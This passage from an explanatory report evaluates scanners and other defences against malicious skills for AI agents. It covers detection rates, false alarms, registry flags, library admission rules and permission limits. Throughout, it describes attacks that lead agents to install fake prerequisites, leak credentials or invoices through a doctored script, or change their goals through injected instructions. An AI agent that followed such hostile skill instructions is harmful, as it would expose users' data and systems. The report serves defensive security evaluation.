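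The table shows five of the configurations. The first three use a language model.

| Scanner | Recall, all malicious skills | Recall, 703 real skills | Harmless skills flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 98.4% | At least 92% | 23.4% | 80.5% |
| Cisco, with a model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% | 71.4% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% | 84.6% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% | 93.2% |
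| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% | 99.5% |

Scanners with a language model catch far more malicious skills but also flag many harmless ones. Without the model, Cisco's scanner catches 35.6% of the malicious skills and flags 9.6% of the harmless ones. Harmless skills also install helper programs, run commands and require access keys, so a scanner has to determine whether the task justifies these actions. Sentry's scanner used Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other two scanners used GPT-5.4-mini, so newer models might give different results.

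Attacks made up only of written instructions are harder to catch than attacks in code. AI-Infra-Guard's recall is 74.8% on written instructions and 99.2% on code, while Cisco's is 83.1% and 96.5%. According to the paper's abstract, the strongest scanner also "collapses" on prompt injection, but Sentry's recall on it is 97.6% in the detailed results.

Guo and colleagues also tried 11 tools built to detect related threats, five for malicious software packages and six for prompt injection. These either missed most malicious skills or flagged most harmless ones, and one flagged every skill in the test. When a skill was flagged only if one tool of each kind agreed, the strictest pairs raised no false alarms but caught at most 5% of the malicious skills.

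### Why 703 real skills test so little

The collection of 703 real skills is repetitive. Of these, 607 ask the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite, as in the ClawHavoc campaign, and two accounts published 569 of them. Guo and colleagues class 609 as malware delivery. VirusTotal, which recognises known malware, caught 99.3% of these but only 3 of the 33 skills that steal credentials. Only 12 skills attack the agent itself, for example by changing its goals or role.

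Some of this repetition comes from the search method. The researchers started from publicly reported skills and then looked for others by the same accounts, so large, well-known campaigns were the most likely to be included.

A firm that judged scanners only by their recall on the real skills would rate VirusTotal highly, but VirusTotal misses nearly four in five malicious skills in the full set. Guo and colleagues included many attack types in the full set in roughly equal numbers to find the gaps in each scanner's coverage, so results on it can't show what share of real attacks a scanner would stop either.

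Results also depended heavily on the test set in a second comparison. In *SKILLLITE*, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran several scanners on MalSkillBench and on the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed in January. SkillWard caught 60.7% of the malicious skills in the first set and 7.1% in the second. AI-Infra-Guard's rates were much closer together, at 91.1% and 87.3%. Most of the scanners ran on a small model, Gemma4:e4b, which may have lowered their scores. Ou and colleagues also report the best overall scores for their own scanner, but two of them had co-written test sets used in the study, so those scores need independent confirmation.

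### When most alarms are false

Precision in MalSkillBench is much higher than it would be in a typical registry, because half of the benchmark's skills are malicious. Suppose that a scanner catches 97% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, a better combination than any in MalSkillBench. Its precision is

r × m / (r × m + f × (1 − m)),

where r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and m the share of skills that are malicious. The table applies this invented scanner to 100,000 skills. The lower share, 0.16%, is what Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed across two registries, and 12% is close to Koi's count for ClawHub in February.

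| | 0.16% malicious | 12% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 160 | 12,000 |
| Malicious skills flagged | 155 | 11,640 |
| Malicious skills missed | 5 | 360 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 1,997 | 1,760 |
| Precision | 7% | 87% |

The scanner is equally accurate in both columns, but a flagged skill is much less likely to be malicious where the share of malicious skills is lower. A registry with the lower share that deleted every flagged skill would remove about 13 harmless skills for each malicious one. It could still use the scanner as a first filter, since reviewers would find 155 of the 160 malicious skills by checking about 2,150 skills instead of 100,000.

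A higher false-positive rate makes this much worse. With Sentry's recall and false-positive rate from MalSkillBench, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be correct at the lower share.

### What registry flags mean

In early 2026, registries flagged far more skills than anyone had confirmed as malicious. ClawHub flagged 46.8% of its skills, skills.sh 23% and SkillsDirectory 6%. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared the scanners behind these figures and checked whether flagged skills still looked suspicious when examined alongside the rest of their source repositories.

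Much of the difference between registries in the share of skills flagged comes from the scanners they use. Cisco's scanner flagged 16.7% of skills on ClawHub and 14.0% on skills.sh. The scanners that skills.sh uses flagged between 3.8% and 13.8%, while the two that ClawHub uses flagged 36.2% and 41.9%.

Five scanners each checked the same 27,111 skills on skills.sh. Together they flagged 8,402, but 6,032 of these were flagged by only one scanner, and all five flagged only 33. A user who sees one warning among several passes therefore can't tell from the count alone whether the warning is correct.

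VirusTotal, one of the two ClawHub scanners, supplied the 36.2% figure, yet it flagged only 4 of MalSkillBench's 4,000 harmless skills, which also came from ClawHub. Guo and colleagues had picked popular skills that had already passed the registry's screening. Their selection probably excluded many skills that VirusTotal would have flagged, which partly explains its near-perfect precision on the benchmark.

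A repository with many skills is also more likely to contain a flagged one. On skills.sh, 19.3% of skills had at least one flag, but 45.9% of repositories contained a flagged skill. If a scanner wrongly flagged 5% of harmless skills at random, a repository with 20 harmless skills would have a 64% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.95²⁰).

For the repository check, Holzbauer and colleagues chose skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 classifier rated high-risk. They sampled 3,000 skill-repository pairs and could download 2,887. A language model then read excerpts from the skill, the project's documentation and up to three code files, and judged whether the skill suited the project and whether the project itself looked malicious. About 72% of the skills matched their project's subject at least moderately.

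Only 15 of the 2,887 pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious. The percentage covers only skills that two scanners had already flagged, so it isn't an estimate of how common malicious skills are overall. The sample also excludes ClawHub, because its skills have no GitHub repository to compare with.

The 0.52% doesn't show that the other flagged skills are harmless, either. A skill counted as suspicious only if it suited its repository and the repository also looked suspicious. This definition would miss a hostile skill in an otherwise legitimate project, or a clone of a whole genuine project, as in the Paperclip attack, if the excerpts contained nothing harmful. Two reviewers judged 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and found all of them benign, but if one repository in ten were malicious, a sample of 18 would still include no malicious ones 15% of the time.

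The check is still cheap enough to help human reviewers decide which alarms to examine first. It cost about $24 for the 3,000 pairs, including repeated attempts.

Disguised skills can evade scanners that check files at installation. A tool that watched the skills' behaviour held up better in a study covered by Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*.

### Managing a library after the scan

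A skill without hostile code can still give bad instructions, or become wrong when the software it describes changes. Controlling such skills requires rules for admitting, updating and removing them.

In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial service from their company, Zep, that writes skills from recorded runs of a customer's agents. For a new skill, the service accepts only evidence from runs that a tool, an authorised person or an outside system has verified as successful; the agent's own report is not enough. Scanners then reject drafts that contain personal or task-specific data, or instructions that came from a tool's output. By default, the service admits drafts that pass its checks, with no human review, but customers can require approval or tests of their own.

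The service saves every change as a new version and keeps the earlier ones, so a person can restore one that worked. If new evidence contradicts a skill, the service records a conflict and leaves the skill out of search results until the conflict is resolved. A maintenance job can also retire an unused skill if its evidence comes from only one successful attempt.

The service also ranks skills by how well they have worked. It multiplies each skill's text-match score in a search by a weight,

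w = (k × n / (n + 1) + s) / (k + t),

where n is the number of separate successful attempts behind the skill, t the number of later uses with a verified result, and s the number of those that succeeded. The constant k sets how much the original evidence counts. If `invoice-matching` came from one successful attempt and k is 4, its weight starts at 0.5. After four successful uses it would rise to 0.75, and after four failures it would fall to 0.25.

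This kind of feedback can lower the ranking of a poor procedure, but it can also raise the ranking of a malicious skill. The doctored `match.py` finds the right mismatches every time, so its weight would rise while it stole the invoices. Chalef and colleagues acknowledge that only a controlled trial can show whether a skill caused a success.

In the service's own trials, published in November, Claude Opus 5.5 attempted tasks from three benchmarks, and the service wrote skills from its successful runs. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then attempted the same tasks with and without those skills. The skills raised the pass rate by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points in all 26 combinations of model, reasoning effort and benchmark.

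Most of the gain came from tasks that Opus had solved. On the banking benchmark, pass rates rose by 17.0 points on tasks that Opus had passed in all four attempts and by 0.6 points on those it had never passed. The trials therefore mainly show that cheaper models can reuse a stronger model's solutions. In a smaller experiment on unseen household games, however, Qwen3-8B improved from 74.6% to 82.8% when its prompt already included a worked example of the same type.

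These gains provide little evidence of how well the safeguards work. In the three main benchmarks, the agents used a frozen copy of the library, so the service couldn't rerank, correct or retire a skill during the test. The trials also didn't compare the library with one built without the admission checks.

*SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing an admission check. Its system splits each finished run into subtasks and judges whether each success came from a skill, the agent's own exploration or something else. Only a successful subtask with a reusable discovery can change the library. The system combines discoveries that support the same change and favors small edits to existing skills where the discoveries fit.

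The next table shows changes in score, in percentage points, compared with the same model without skills. The first two methods build a library as the agent works through the tasks. The third uses a fixed collection of 10,000 curated public skills. All runs used Codex.

| Benchmark and model | SkillsVote's admission rules | Skills from finished runs, without those rules | Curated public skills |
|---|---|---|---|
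| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.2 | +2.6 | +2.6 | +3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 mini | +1.1 | −4.1 | +4.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.5 | +0.9 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | +2.7 | +1.0 | −3.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4 mini | +2.6 | +2.3 | +1.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.5 | +1.2 | −2.6 | −2.3 |

The method with admission rules never lowered the overall score, while the method without them lowered it three times. The differences are small, though. The 0.9-point gain is four more successful runs out of 445, and each SWE-Bench Pro score comes from running the tasks only once. The first two methods also differ in what they store, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

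The curated public skills lowered the score in three of six cases, including both comparisons with GPT-5.5, the strongest model. Curation therefore doesn't guarantee that skills will help a capable agent.

Choosing skills before each task reduced the harm from a poor library. On the 30 hardest Terminal-Bench tasks, an agent with direct access to the library that SkillsVote had built during the test gained 3.3 points on tasks that improved and lost 6.7 on tasks that got worse. With preselection, the gains and losses were 6.0 points each. Preselection also helped with a better library, built from earlier practice tasks, where gains rose from 11.3 to 15.3 points and losses fell from 3.3 to 2.0. The reported results cover poor and unsuitable skills but not hostile ones.

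### Fixed copies and trusted sources

Attackers have changed skills after review, so a check protects users only if they receive the checked version. Skills.sh sends users to GitHub for the files, while ClawHub distributes its own copies. Holzbauer and colleagues found that skills.sh and SkillsDirectory listed 121 skills from seven abandoned repositories that an attacker could have taken over. They reserved the account names to prevent this and advised the registries to distribute the files themselves. They also recommend snapshots that nobody can alter.

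If the wholesaler kept a fixed copy of the approved version of `invoice-matching`, it would be safe from a hostile update but would miss the author's correction to the tax calculation. Somebody would have to review each new version before replacing the old one. A fixed copy also gives the wholesaler no control over a web page that the skill tells the agent to read, which was the weakness in AIR's experiment.

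Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources, but users must decide which sources to trust. Install counts are a poor guide because publishers can inflate them. A GitHub account doesn't prove much either. ClawHub and SkillsDirectory require publishers to use one, but the TrojanPony attacker had stolen a real developer's access token. Skills.sh has no sign-in for publishers and lists a skill once somebody installs it with the site's command-line tool. Holzbauer and colleagues call for stronger publisher authentication, but they don't measure how much less often skills from verified publishers are malicious.

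### Limited permissions

Permissions can limit the damage even when nobody has recognised a skill as hostile. If the wholesaler's harness lets `match.py` read only the invoices and the order list, and blocks its internet access, the doctored copy can't upload them. But a legitimate skill that looks up exchange rates online would fail too. Nor would these limits stop `invoice-reconciliation`, the misleading skill that applies another firm's procedure, because it needs no more access than the correct one.

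Blocking network connections is a stronger safeguard than a written rule, which some models in Skill-Inject often ignored. In the 2025 demonstration by Schmotz and colleagues, network limits stopped the fake backup but didn't prevent every leak.

Another safeguard is to require human approval before the agent gains access to sensitive tools. Zep's customers can require it for every skill that uses tools they select, such as those that move money. The trials in *Learning by Doing* admitted skills automatically, so they don't show how often a human reviewer would catch a bad one.

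Neither Skill-Inject, which compares written policies, nor the 2025 demonstration measures how much protection limited permissions provide. Measuring this would require running the same attacks and ordinary tasks under broad and narrow permissions, then counting the harmful actions and the tasks the agent could no longer finish.
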